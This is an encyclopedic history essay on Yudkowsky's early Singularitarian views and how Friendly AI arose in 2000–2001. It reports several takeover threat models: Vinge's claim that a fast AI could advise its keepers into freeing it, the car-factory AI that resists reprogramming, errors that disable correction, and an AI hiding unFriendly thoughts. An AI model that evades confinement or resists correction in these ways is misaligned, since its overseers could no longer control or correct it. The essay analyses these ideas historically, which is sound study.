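# Friendly AI as a Precaution: The Singularitarian Case That the First Human-Level AI Must Be Made Helpful

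## The Singularity and its activists before Friendly AI

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that benefits human beings, does not harm them, and stays that way as it rewrites its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, developed the idea in 2000 and 2001 within a small group of futurists who called themselves Singularitarians and wanted to create greater-than-human intelligence soon. Yudkowsky came to believe that the first AI with roughly human abilities could destroy humanity unless its builders had made it Friendly, and he made the case at book length in *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. His argument for caution kept most of the Singularitarians' premises.

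### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The oldest of those premises comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not say how to make it docile or how fast the explosion would run. He put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times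 one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and the expectation that machines would take control to Alan Turing in 1951.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. Once such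 minds drove progress, it would speed up and produce still greater minds in even less time. He chose the name "Singularity" because existing models of the future would fail at that point. Vinge thought Good had missed the worst consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would fail because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers could give them advice that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. Competition would also defeat any ban. Vinge considered human extinction a possible result. He thought people's only freedom was to set the initial conditions, and admitted that nobody might know which way to push.

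### Seed AI, hard takeoff and the nanotechnology deadline

Neither man offered a construction plan. Yudkowsky's plan was "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own design. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a system that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to do so again, until it passes human ability. Yudkowsky expected an AI to be good at this because it could have a component specialised for code, as the human brain has a visual cortex specialised for sight. Without one, he thought, a human programmer works like a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. The nearest thing to a working example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced promising results in fields from game-playing to chip design. Eurisko had not come near human intelligence,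 and Yudkowsky thought that a true seed AI would take a great deal of original design work.

How long the rise to superintelligence takes matters as much as whether it happens. In a "hard takeoff," an AI goes from roughly human ability, or less, to superintelligence within hours or weeks, leaving people almost no time to notice and correct a mistake. Vinge had already imagined the human era ending a month or two after the first breakthrough, or perhaps a day or two, and pointed to a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. These figures had little support. Vinge said he had only analogies to go on, chiefly the rise of humans among animals that adapted more slowly.

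The Singularitarians were also in a hurry because of molecular nanotechnology, then hypothetical machinery that would build objects atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in his book *Engines of Creation*. One feared accident was "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape control and consume their surroundings. Yudkowsky thought deliberate war was far more likely and far deadlier. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in features that make their use unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected organisations to race to develop military versions and then immediately use them for blackmail or attack.

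To turn this fear into a schedule he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, assuming that none of the others came first:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in *The Plan to Singularity* |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | even odds by 2010, or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |

Without intervention, then, the weapons would arrive about ten years before the AI. Yudkowsky also thought AI was easier to accelerate than uploading, which had no realistic chance of arriving first. The timetable depended on the date in its first row, which was a guess based on other people's guesses. Drexler's guess, printed in a magazine in 1995, was 2015. Yudkowsky chose an earlier date after reports of breakthroughs and large investments, and he conceded that he found the actual descent into war hard to picture. The weapons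 did not arrive in 2010 and have not arrived since.

### From believer to activist

These ideas circulated among the Extropians, a movement centred in California that looked to technology for longer life, greater intelligence and settlement in space. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the movement's magazine gave rise to a social network that led to an email list in 1991. The essay describes the philosophy of the founder, Max More, as roughly a mix of Ayn Rand's individualism and Nietzsche. The Observer (1995) reported that members had T-shirts, a special handshake and a habit of taking new surnames. Max More had been Max O'Connor, and another notable member went by Mark Plus.

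Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed that technological progress will bring about a singularity in human history. Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who would also act. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term reproduces his recollection that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, received it, and defined it to involve activism.

Yudkowsky had for some time been presenting the Singularity separately from Extropianism. A reply on the Extropians list by Twirlip of Greymist (1996), *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, quotes him telling fellow enthusiasts to avoid the word "Extropian" unless necessary, since they were packaging the idea and "not the cult phenomenon". In April 1999, aged nineteen, he opened his own mailing list. Its charter, which he posted to the Extropians list as *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), describes people interested in bringing about the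 Singularity "as fast as possible". The new list was to be a practical forum for projects, businesses and advice, with a relaxed entry standard for millionaires. He barred discussion of whether a future is desirable in principle, and of philosophy, ethics and morality except for a brief citation against a specific proposal. He called such questions "entirely legitimate" and said they could be argued on the Extropians list, so the rule was about keeping a work list on topic. Still, it meant that people planning to build a superintelligence would not debate on their own list whether the result would be good.

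A broader mailing list, SL4, followed. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000 and says the list covered transhumanism (the use of technology to go beyond human limits), superintelligent AI and existential risks, among other subjects. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky used for how much future technology a person can contemplate comfortably.

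On 1 January 2000, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable "and who works to that end". Believing that it will happen was no longer enough. Yudkowsky treated activism as a matter of degree: helping when a chance comes along counts for 25 per cent, looking for chances for 50, and planning and creating them for 80. He also required a Singularitarian to be willing to share everyone else's fate, which excluded anyone who hoped to upload first and rule the rest of humanity, even if the scheme would produce a Singularity.

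The surviving text is a revision of 19 April 2001 and mentions Friendly AI several times. It also retains older material, including a passage that describes the creation of the Singularity Institute, in July 2000, as a future event. The document is good evidence for the movement's original outlook, but some sentences may not date from January 2000.

### The case for speed

The plainest argument in the *Principles* is based on the number of people who die. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 human beings die every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. At that rate, about 55 million people die each year. A superintelligence might end death, poverty, cruelty and stupidity, and allow endless growth for everyone, a prospect he called Apotheosis. Delay would therefore condemn many people now living to die of old age. He added that his four grandparents were alive and that he would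 like them to stay that way. By this argument, every year of waiting means more preventable deaths, but only if the superintelligence does save people.

The argument from survival was meant to hold even for someone less hopeful. Yudkowsky reasoned that somebody will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that humanity can choose only which comes first. Unlike a weapon, he argued, intelligence "can have conscience." Safeguards might hold for a while, but over a thousand years someone would build an AI or alter a brain regardless of the rules.

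In the *Plan* he set such choices out as arithmetic. For each action, list the possible futures, multiply the value of each by its probability given that action, and add up:

V(A) = Σ P(F | A) × V(F)

Yudkowsky gave an example in which one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity, while another has a 20 per cent chance of war and a 45 per cent chance of a Singularity. The first action raises the probability of a Singularity by 5 percentage points and that of war by 10. If all other futures have value zero, it is the better choice only if a Singularity is more than twice as good as the war is bad. The method therefore has no built-in bias towards haste. Yudkowsky said that he never did the sums and used the formula only to find rough rules, the first of which was not to lose permanently.

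His haste came from the assumptions he put into his formula. He thought that even if minds that began as human uploads would be nicer than minds that began as AI, this would not justify hindering AI, because fighting among the technologists would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely. He argued that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". The later dispute about safety begins with this claim. If almost any superintelligence is far better than a nanotechnology war, time spent improving its character is time lost. That conclusion fails if some superintelligences are as bad as the war, and his formula would show this.

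The *Principles* give several reasons, under the heading of Nonsuppression, for not slowing down nanotechnology to give AI more time. A ban in the industrial democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, much as Vinge had argued about automation. For every person who loves one technology and fears a second, there is probably another who feels the reverse, and if each sabotages the other's work, less thoughtful people will be left to develop both. A law on nanotechnology would also make it easier to pass one on AI. Finally, people with evolved emotions cannot trust themselves to know which technology will be needed, and nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for the AI's hardware.

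He allowed exceptions for trying to stop existing weapons from proliferating and for opposing a project that had deliberately moved against one's own. But the last of his grounds seems inconsistent with the rest of the programme. If human judgement is too unreliable to justify delaying a technology, it is hard to see why it should be reliable enough to justify rushing the one technology that nobody could later recall.

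Yudkowsky considered what would follow if people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, Singularitarians included. He wrote that even this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He ranked it well below Apotheosis and presented it as the best of a bad set of options, not as something to wish for. Still, the passage shows how much he valued the existence of a greater mind, apart from anything it might do for people.

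### The Plan and the institute

*The Plan to Singularity* went public on the same New Year's Day. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it to the Extropians in a notice titled *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, which gave a target date of 2010. In the plan itself, he called 2005 preferable. He explained that these dates were deadlines for beating nanotechnology, not forecasts.

Yudkowsky believed that no single team could afford to build a mind, so he planned to recruit the software industry. As with the Linux operating system, volunteers would first write an open-source AI framework, whose code anyone could read, use and improve. Early versions would only help programmers write and debug their code. By his figure, information technology then made up half of American capital spending, so even a modest saving would attract companies, and their improvements would go back into the shared framework. A non-profit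 institute would pay for the prototype and later for the seed AI, which would run on rented supercomputers. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start, but that it would take $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

In the plan, governments are mainly an obstacle. He wanted the project to resist regulation of AI, evade any that passed, and keep copies of its work in several offshore locations so that it could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Under a complete ban, the programmers might have to work anonymously and underground. The longest section in the table of contents covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first, including space stations where a remnant of humanity could survive. No section title concerns the AI's goals, and the seed AI was to enhance itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next".

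The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded on 27 July 2000. Timelines names its founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, and gives its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", though that wording comes from annual tax forms and may be later than the founding. The institute soon dropped much of the plan that had called for its creation. Yudkowsky now thought that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed, and a private research team replaced the planned open-source industry. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, its announcement, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, still gave its long-term purpose as directly implementing the Singularity.

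### Superintelligent and super-ethical

Building the most powerful agent in history and letting it choose its own course looks reckless unless one expects it to choose well, as Yudkowsky did. In the revised *Principles*, he recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". By April 2001 his confidence was shaken, but he still marked the equation as probably true. He listed as unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness and love to human beings.

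The belief rested on Yudkowsky's view that intelligence was the essence of decision and therefore of morality. He thought a Neanderthal could not have followed modern moral arguments, and he expected that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found as he had already found. A human who fixed the goals of a greater mind would therefore be putting the worse judge in charge of the better one. If superintelligences broke humanity up for spare atoms, perhaps they would be right to, and people intelligent enough to understand the reasons would agree. On this view, a programmer had no moral knowledge worth building into an AI. Any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to be good, so the remaining task was to get one running before the nanotechnologists finished their work.

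## How Friendly AI began as a contingency plan, 2000 to 2001

Yudkowsky's confidence that a superintelligence would be good depended on there being an objective good for it to find. If there is none, a mind that searches for one will find nothing, and its intelligence will not protect anyone. He knew of this possibility early on but had an argument for ignoring it. Friendly AI began in 2000, when he noticed that other people might have reasons not to ignore it.

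### Why the bad case seemed not to matter

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in December 1996, in reply to Twirlip of Greymist on the Extropians list. He wrote that most goals serve some further goal, as when a person crosses the room to get a tissue to stop an itch. A mind that keeps asking what justifies its goals, he argued, will eventually look for one that justifies itself. He called that goal the Meaning of Life and thought it would be the same for every observer. Since he had not found it, he adopted an "Interim Meaning", which was to find the real one by way of a Singularity, and he thought a superintelligence could reason the same way. He believed such a mind would know if human lives had objective meaning, and wrote that if they did not, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

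By 1997 he had turned this into a calculation, according to his own later account in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others. The value of an action A is then

V(A) = p × V₁(A) + (1 − p) × V₀(A)

where V₁ is the action's value if there is an objective good and V₀ its value if there is none. In the second case, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero. V₀ is therefore the same for all actions and cannot affect which of them comes out best, so one may act as if life has meaning even if p is small. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, and the sensible course was to build a mind that could. Anyone who warned that the mind would wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and in the latter case building it would be no worse than not building it.

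The algebra is correct, but the assumption that V₀ is the same for every action is wrong. Yudkowsky later traced the mistake to equating what is right with an argument that would compel any mind. He had supposed that without such an argument there could be no grounds for preferring one outcome to another, but people who want to go on living do not usually wait for one.

Other members of the list had been telling him similar things for years. In December 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He proposed building in strong moral drives, with a high value on human survival, and taking as many precautions as time allowed. Yudkowsky (1998), who then considered a programmed morality both unnecessary and dangerous, called this "exactly the wrong answer". A programmer who tells an AI to preserve humans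 has to define "human", and an AI with too rigid a definition could keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to change or relieve their boredom. He expected errors in the original goals either to cancel out or to build up as the AI grew more intelligent, and he thought they would reliably cancel out only if the AI looked for correct answers. Where the alternative was extermination, he gave built-in "coercions" a 1 per cent chance of producing a paradise. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that an AI was kind to humans.

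Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, rejected the argument's first step, that value is either objective or nonexistent, because a goal can have value only for the agent who holds it. Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had "decoupled" the AI's interim goals from objective morality. The AI had only to assume that one option in any choice was the most correct, and readers could add "to the AI". In November another list member, quoted by Robert Bradbury, described what might happen if Yudkowsky built an AI whose only goal was to find absolute morality. It would keep failing, conclude that it needed more intelligence, and turn all available matter, including people, into computers. Yudkowsky could not count this outcome as bad in his calculation, because it arises in the case he had cancelled.

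### People who would rather live anyway

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he changed his mind. At the start of 2000, he believed he had proved that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was. He concluded that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over the project, which mattered to him because he found the idea of factions fighting over the Singularity unbearably stupid. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless.

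Yudkowsky's ready answer was that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting people's preferences. But this addressed what an AI should do in a meaningless world, while the difficulty was what people would do beforehand. Anyone with a wish about what should happen if life is meaningless already has a motive to oppose a project that ignores that wish and support a rival that respects it. That opposition would hamper Yudkowsky's project even if life turned out to be meaningful, the only case he had thought worth considering.

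A fallback morality would remove the motive. In terms of the formula, it leaves V₁ unchanged and gives people something they want under V₀, so on Yudkowsky's own premises the only possible objection was that it might take a long time to design. He wrote in 2008 that he had not known the problem would be especially difficult.

Yudkowsky also remembered a more personal reason, that he did not want to take money Brian Atkins might regret giving. Atkins was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer not to die, whether or not life had a meaning. Yudkowsky did not think keeping quiet would solve the problem, because he believed that people are poor deceivers and that someone might invent a reliable lie detector within thirty years.

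Records from the time support part of this. On 13 March 2000 Yudkowsky was arguing on the Extropians list with D. den Otter, who would rather upload himself than trust his survival to an AI. Yudkowsky's alternative was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for civilisation and stop its inhabitants from harming one another. He described the goals he would give it as suggestions, meant to provide "a default and maximally happy scenario for the human species" in case the mind discovered no motivations of its own. If there was nothing for it to discover, he added, his scenario could not be objectively inferior to any other. This was already the contingency plan, four months before the institute existed. Concern for the man funding the institute can hardly have given him the idea, though it may well have persuaded him to work on it full-time.

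The worry about opposition, however, runs through the whole message. He asked den Otter whether announcing a plan to upload first and erase everyone else would create enough resistance to defeat it. He had considered letting programmers override the Sysop, but decided that the social anxiety this would cause outweighed the danger of having no override. He had also considered making the AI pause before it could discover an objective morality, so that uploaded humans could enjoy about two million years of subjective time in a few real hours. He was willing to waste the hours if that would "relieve a few anxieties", but he doubted the pause would hold, because an AI unsure whether it should stop would reason that one more upgrade would settle the question.

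On 6 September Yudkowsky explained how the two cases would fit together. The AI would discard its initial suggestions if there is an objective morality and keep them if there is none. It should not discard them until it has found a better alternative. Learning that they have no ultimate justification would not be enough, since the programmers would have admitted that from the start. This partly answers the list member who feared an endless search, because people would stay protected while the AI searched. A week later Yudkowsky wrote that he now believed, as he had not two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals in case life has no meaning. He was encouraged because he had reorganised his own goals in the same two-part way and the fallback had not collapsed into the search. His experience is weak evidence about a program that can rewrite itself. In the same message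 he said he would have to drop his other work and write a web page about Friendly AI.

The plan still protected humans only if nothing was objectively good. If there was an objective good and it required their deaths, the AI would discard the suggestions and the humans would die. Den Otter feared this, and Yudkowsky told him that they were "fundamentally and mortally opposed" on whether an AI's discovery of objective meaning would be a bad thing. The argument from opposition also applies here, because a person who prefers to live even if a true morality says otherwise has a motive to support a rival project. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter would agree with the true morality if he were intelligent enough, but people would have to use the intelligence they already had to decide whether to oppose the project.

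Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, doubted the other half of the design. He argued that an AI cannot choose its own goals from nothing, because choosing requires a ranking and a ranking already contains goals. Yudkowsky replied on 5 September, "Then there's no problem, is there?" If Finney was right, an AI would at least not abandon the goals it had been given. But his objection also implies that the supposed contingency is the normal case, because programmers have to supply the standard by which even an AI searching for the true morality would recognise it.

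By mid-September Yudkowsky was thinking less about which goals to write down. In a passage that Matt Gingell quoted on 19 September, Yudkowsky imagined a "Friendliness Seeker", an AI that starts out friendly and has the purpose of remaining so, whatever happens to the design of its mind. Its programmers would admit to it that they did not know everything. Gingell objected that someone would first have to tie the notion of friendliness to something definite. His objection raised a question about how to build an AI, which Yudkowsky's earlier philosophy had given him no reason to ask.

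### How the fallback made room for doubt

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, described Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having a fallback unintentionally made it easier for him to admit doubt. Before, doubting that a superintelligence would be good meant doubting that humanity had any way out. Afterwards, he could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then a 20 per cent chance, and still keep the plan. He was not proud of this. Because he never had to face one large mistake, he made small adjustments and repaired his old strategy after each one.

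He wrote these essays seven or eight years after the events and largely from memory. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he warned that he did not trust his reconstruction of the 1997 argument, and asked readers not to make him reread his old writings because it was too painful. Those writings show that his views developed less evenly than the essays suggest. In the March 2000 message he had already called AI motivations "a coinflip", saying they might be nice or might wipe people out. Five days later, when den Otter pressed him on the odds, Yudkowsky conceded that he had pulled a figure of 30 per cent for the AI route "out of thin air", but he defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He thought anything higher was unjustifiable because so much was unknown and because the sky shows no sign of older civilisations. Anything lower, he argued, would require knowing that programmers could not give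 an AI stable goals, or that it would find hostile ones of its own, and nobody knew either.

These odds are much worse than the phrase "unlikely event" suggests. But they don't measure Yudkowsky's belief in an objective morality, since he thought an AI might kill everyone because that was the right thing to do. His clearest early statement about that belief is from 6 November 2000, when he wrote that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as his default assumption. He said he had "since gotten over this" and could now discuss the subject entirely in terms of cause and effect. According to the 2008 account, he had not yet admitted to any important mistake in 2001, but the November message is at least a partial admission.

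Yudkowsky did not follow it through. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he still called the old equation of superintelligence with ethics probably true, but wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He refused to hope for any happy ending that contravened the ultimate good. If there was no ultimate good, he would choose endless growth for every human being as his purpose. He was applying the two branches of the September design to himself. So the later account is right that the old belief outlived the invention of Friendly AI, but its smooth slope from 10 to 20 per cent looks like an illustration.

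It is harder to check whether the fallback caused the doubt. The first message to describe the fallback also calls the odds a coinflip, and even odds are an obvious reason to want a fallback. The doubt and the fallback probably influenced each other.

### The same hurry

The whole programme was based on the assumption that AI, unlike other powerful technologies, could not be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that when he gave up this assumption, he should have stopped and rethought everything that depended on it, but he did so only some years later. In 2001 he still wanted to start immediately with his best current idea, still thought openness was good and secrecy bad, and still repeated the standard arguments against government control. He had dropped the open-source project to save resources, and he did not mention danger in the note he added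 to *The Plan to Singularity*.

The promised web page had meanwhile outgrown the paper it was to accompany. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced a draft on 18 April after eight months of work. The draft was 740 kilobytes long, and the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his technical paper on seed AI, was 360. He published it for open commentary, with an index of frequently asked questions. Judging by the table of contents, his politics had not changed. Under policies and their effects, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up a dangerous technology voluntarily) with minus signs and selective support with a plus.

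The journalist Declan McCullagh reported on the draft for Wired the next day, under the title "Making HAL Your Pal". Leitl (2001) forwarded Yudkowsky's reply to the Extropians in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*. Yudkowsky liked the title and the summary, in which McCullagh asked what would keep an AI friendly once it was far more intelligent than humans. He complained that the article said too much about his life and too little about the design, and wanted it to explain that the AI wants Friendliness rather than having it imposed. His reply closely matches his later memory of the three points he regretted. He wrote that the institute had no code, said so everywhere, and was begging for the money to start writing some. He saw a good chance that the government would "interfere and mess up the Singularity". He also wrote that he did not necessarily expect to succeed,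 and had chosen the actions with the best available chance.

Yudkowsky's work went more slowly than his rhetoric suggested. On the same day, he told list members who had offered to help that work on Flare, the institute's planned programming language, could not begin without at least one full-time person to run it, and that he had been too busy with Friendly AI. The institute had written nothing partly because it lacked money and partly because its only prominent theorist had spent eight months on what began as a precaution against an improbable case. Yet in September 2000 he had claimed that he could write the Sysop's complete instructions at once if he had to, with some dangerous shortcuts and a temporary reliance on trustworthy humans. The finished text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed in June.

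### What other Singularitarians believed

Few of the others left a statement of their views. The most useful is *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a list of questions and answers that Gordon Worley edited for readers who already knew transhumanist ideas. Worley gave no date, but he treated Friendly AI as an established idea, so this version is later than the discussions of 2000. He wrote that the *Principles* were only Yudkowsky's ideas about what Singularitarians should be. His own answers may be no more representative, but he was trying to describe a group and reported what most of its members agreed on.

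Worley thought that if humanity built an AI at that time and let it bring about the Singularity, the chances of its being unFriendly, dumb or evil were all very high, because nobody had enough experience of writing general intelligence. He expected the risk to fall significantly within a few years as researchers worked out Friendly AI. He did not think the risk justified delay, because the research that brought the Singularity nearer would also make it safer, and an early Singularity would save millions of lives.

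Worley's conclusion does not follow easily from his estimates. At the death rate Yudkowsky had cited, just under 1 per cent of the roughly 6 billion people then alive would die during a year's delay. Counting only those lives, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point, and Worley expected a large drop from a high starting level. The case for haste therefore needs another danger that grows about as fast as the risk from AI falls, such as Yudkowsky's nanotechnological war. It could also rest on Worley's claim that progress and safety come from the same research, but his warning about an AI built at once assumes that somebody could make an AI intelligent before making it Friendly.

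Worley also differed from Yudkowsky about which failure to worry about. His main concern was an evil AI that would seize all matter for its own use. He thought "dumb" AIs a minor problem, such as one that is told to love its creator and fills the universe with copies of him, and he was sure that any serious project would easily prevent such things. Yudkowsky had explained on the Extropians list in September 2000 that an AI would need no hostile motive to use humans for spare parts. It might simply see no particular difference between them and other matter. The AI that misunderstands an instruction to love is also close to the case Yudkowsky had put to Bostrom in 1998, of an AI with a bad definition of "human".

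Worley suggested that by 2040 people could, as a last resort, get a Friendly AI by brute force, using something like a genetic algorithm to try all possible code until they found one. He did not explain how people would survive any unFriendly AIs that the search produced first. The draft that Yudkowsky announced in April 2001 contains a section on directed evolution, and its conclusion is headed "Evolution is not safe".

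## The 2001 argument that the first system must be right

Friendly AI began as a fallback in case there was no objective good for a superintelligence to find. By June 2001 Yudkowsky seems to have thought there was none. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he defined an objective morality as a set of facts that would persuade any general intelligence to adopt a particular goal, and called it "probably nonexistent". A glossary entry is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but the book's argument doesn't depend on anyone discovering the good. The argument is about a machine that becomes very powerful very quickly and acts on whatever goals it has.

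### The premises

Yudkowsky spread his reasoning over several chapters and did not number the steps. In order, they are:

1. An AI that can rewrite its own design may go from about human ability to far beyond it within weeks or hours.
2. The first AI to do this could gain nearly absolute physical power over the world.
3. An AI's goals come from its design, not from instincts like those of human beings.
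4. Nobody could undo some of the errors in those goals.

Conclusion: the first AI able to improve itself past human level must already be Friendly when it starts.

Yudkowsky's case for speed begins by comparing neurons, which fire about 200 times a second, with transistors, which he put at two billion cycles a second. He thought that a machine using such transistors to the full might go "a very, very long way in an hour". An AI could also add hardware as well as rewrite its code. The ten-million-to-one ratio between transistor and neuron speeds exaggerates the advantage, because a brain works its synapses in parallel. By his own figures, a brain performs up to about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a single chip of March 2001 performed about 10⁹. An AI that needed 10¹⁷ operations a second would have occupied a hundred million chips and could not have grown much by adding more. A hard takeoff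 in 2001 therefore required a design that used far less computation than the brain, and nobody knew whether one existed.

Yudkowsky wrote that the first self-modifying AI beyond human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". One route to that power was through proteins. Commercial laboratories already made DNA to order and turned DNA into protein, so he argued that a mind that could work out how proteins fold could go straight on to nanotechnology. AI systems have since learned to predict the folded shapes of most known proteins, but the nanotechnology he described has not followed, which suggests that he left out some difficult steps. He did not think the AI would need nanotechnology, however. He counted an unFriendly AI beyond human level as probably a total loss for humanity even if it sat in a basement with no Internet connection and only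 a text terminal. He asked readers to take this for granted, treating it as a matter for the theory of the Singularity.

A Friendly AI would also have this power, and might use all of it or none. The premise is only that nobody could stop an AI that chose to take over, not that one will.

What an AI would choose depends on its goals. Human selfishness and resentment are complicated products of evolution, and the Singularity Institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), compares expecting them to appear in source code with expecting pepperoni pizza to grow on palm trees. The same is true of kindness. Builders who assume that an AI will be resentful therefore guard against the wrong faults, while those who assume it will be decent neglect to make it so. An AI could also do harm without malice. In a story that Yudkowsky recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, people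 ask an AI to solve a mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone in the process. So builders may set an AI's goals and still not give it the ones they intended.

A second example in *What is Friendly AI?* shows how such a mistake could become permanent. An AI in a car factory has the absolute goal of painting cars green, and the factory decides that it wants red ones. If the AI can modify itself, it will foresee that a new goal would lead it to paint fewer cars green, so it will resist the change. A very young AI would fail to stop the programmers, but a much more capable one might succeed. Yudkowsky called an error nonrecoverable if it wipes out, disables or bypasses the means of correcting errors. If self-improvement takes years, programmers have time to find such an error while they can still overrule the AI, but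 if it takes hours, they must have found it beforehand.

### Why human equivalence is already dangerous

Yudkowsky worried about AI reaching human level because he thought it would probably not stay there. One more person of ordinary ability, even a malicious one, does not threaten the species. But in a hard takeoff, he wrote, AIs of roughly human intelligence "would exist very briefly, if at all".

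A human-level AI can read its own source code, which no human can do with their own brain, and it can move to a faster machine. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that an AI of approximately human ability plus a nanocomputer equals a superintelligence. By the figures in his glossary, a one-kilogram nanocomputer would perform about ten thousand times as many operations a second as a brain. A human-equivalent mind that could use all of that extra computing power to think faster would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

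He did consider a world in which AIs of human ability live among people as colleagues and citizens. Friendly ones might work on defences against nanotechnology but refuse to work on weapons, or contribute to political debates without bias. But he treated this as a scenario other people liked to postulate. His remark about the nanocomputer comes from his discussion of it.

Takeoff might even begin below human level. Yudkowsky thought the threshold depended on how much computing power a system had and how good it was at rewriting its own code. Neither is related to how much its builders have taught it about Friendliness. The later AI arrived, the more computing power would be available, and the less intelligent a system might be when it first became able to take off.

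In this argument, then, human-equivalent AI is dangerous almost entirely because of how quickly it could surpass human level. If near-human AIs remained near-human for decades, people could study them and correct the bad ones. Large numbers of them might still be dangerous, but showing that would require a different argument.

### Designing for the heaviest load

Yudkowsky thought a designer of Friendly AI should plan for a fast takeoff without waiting to find out how fast it would be. A conservative forecaster estimating a toll bridge's revenue might assume half as many drivers as expected, but a conservative engineer designing the bridge might assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will be slow and weak, while a cautious designer assumes that it will be fast and strong. A bridge built for tanks can also carry a minivan,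 and he thought an AI that stays Friendly while controlling nanotechnology would probably stay Friendly while running city traffic.

He listed his assumptions in two tables. The first six rows below contrast a forecaster's caution with a designer's, and the other seven contrast easy conditions for the design with hard ones. The last column compares each hard assumption with the expectations he stated elsewhere in the book.

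| Question | Easier assumption | Conservative assumption for Friendly AI | Did he expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does self-improvement proceed? | Slowly, with human help or practical experience | Rapidly and by itself, with no human input during changes | Yes |
| What does it take to start? | Nearly human intelligence | Self-modification, without general intelligence | A remote possibility |
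| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years | Weeks or hours | Yes, as the likeliest case |
| What must Friendliness survive? | Minor changes in intelligence and outlook | Drastic changes in both | Yes |
| Does the AI need people? | Yes, it must cooperate to survive | No, it has its own nanotechnology | Yes |
| Can people correct mistakes? | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version must pass human level with zero nonrecoverable errors | Yes |
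| Are hardware and software reliable? | Yes | No | He wanted a margin for it |
| What does the AI run on? | One processor, or several matched ones | Mismatched hardware or untrusted machines across the Internet | No, at least at first |
| Can people see what it is thinking? | Yes, well enough to know that it is Friendly | No, and it could probably hide unFriendly thoughts | He gave no forecast |
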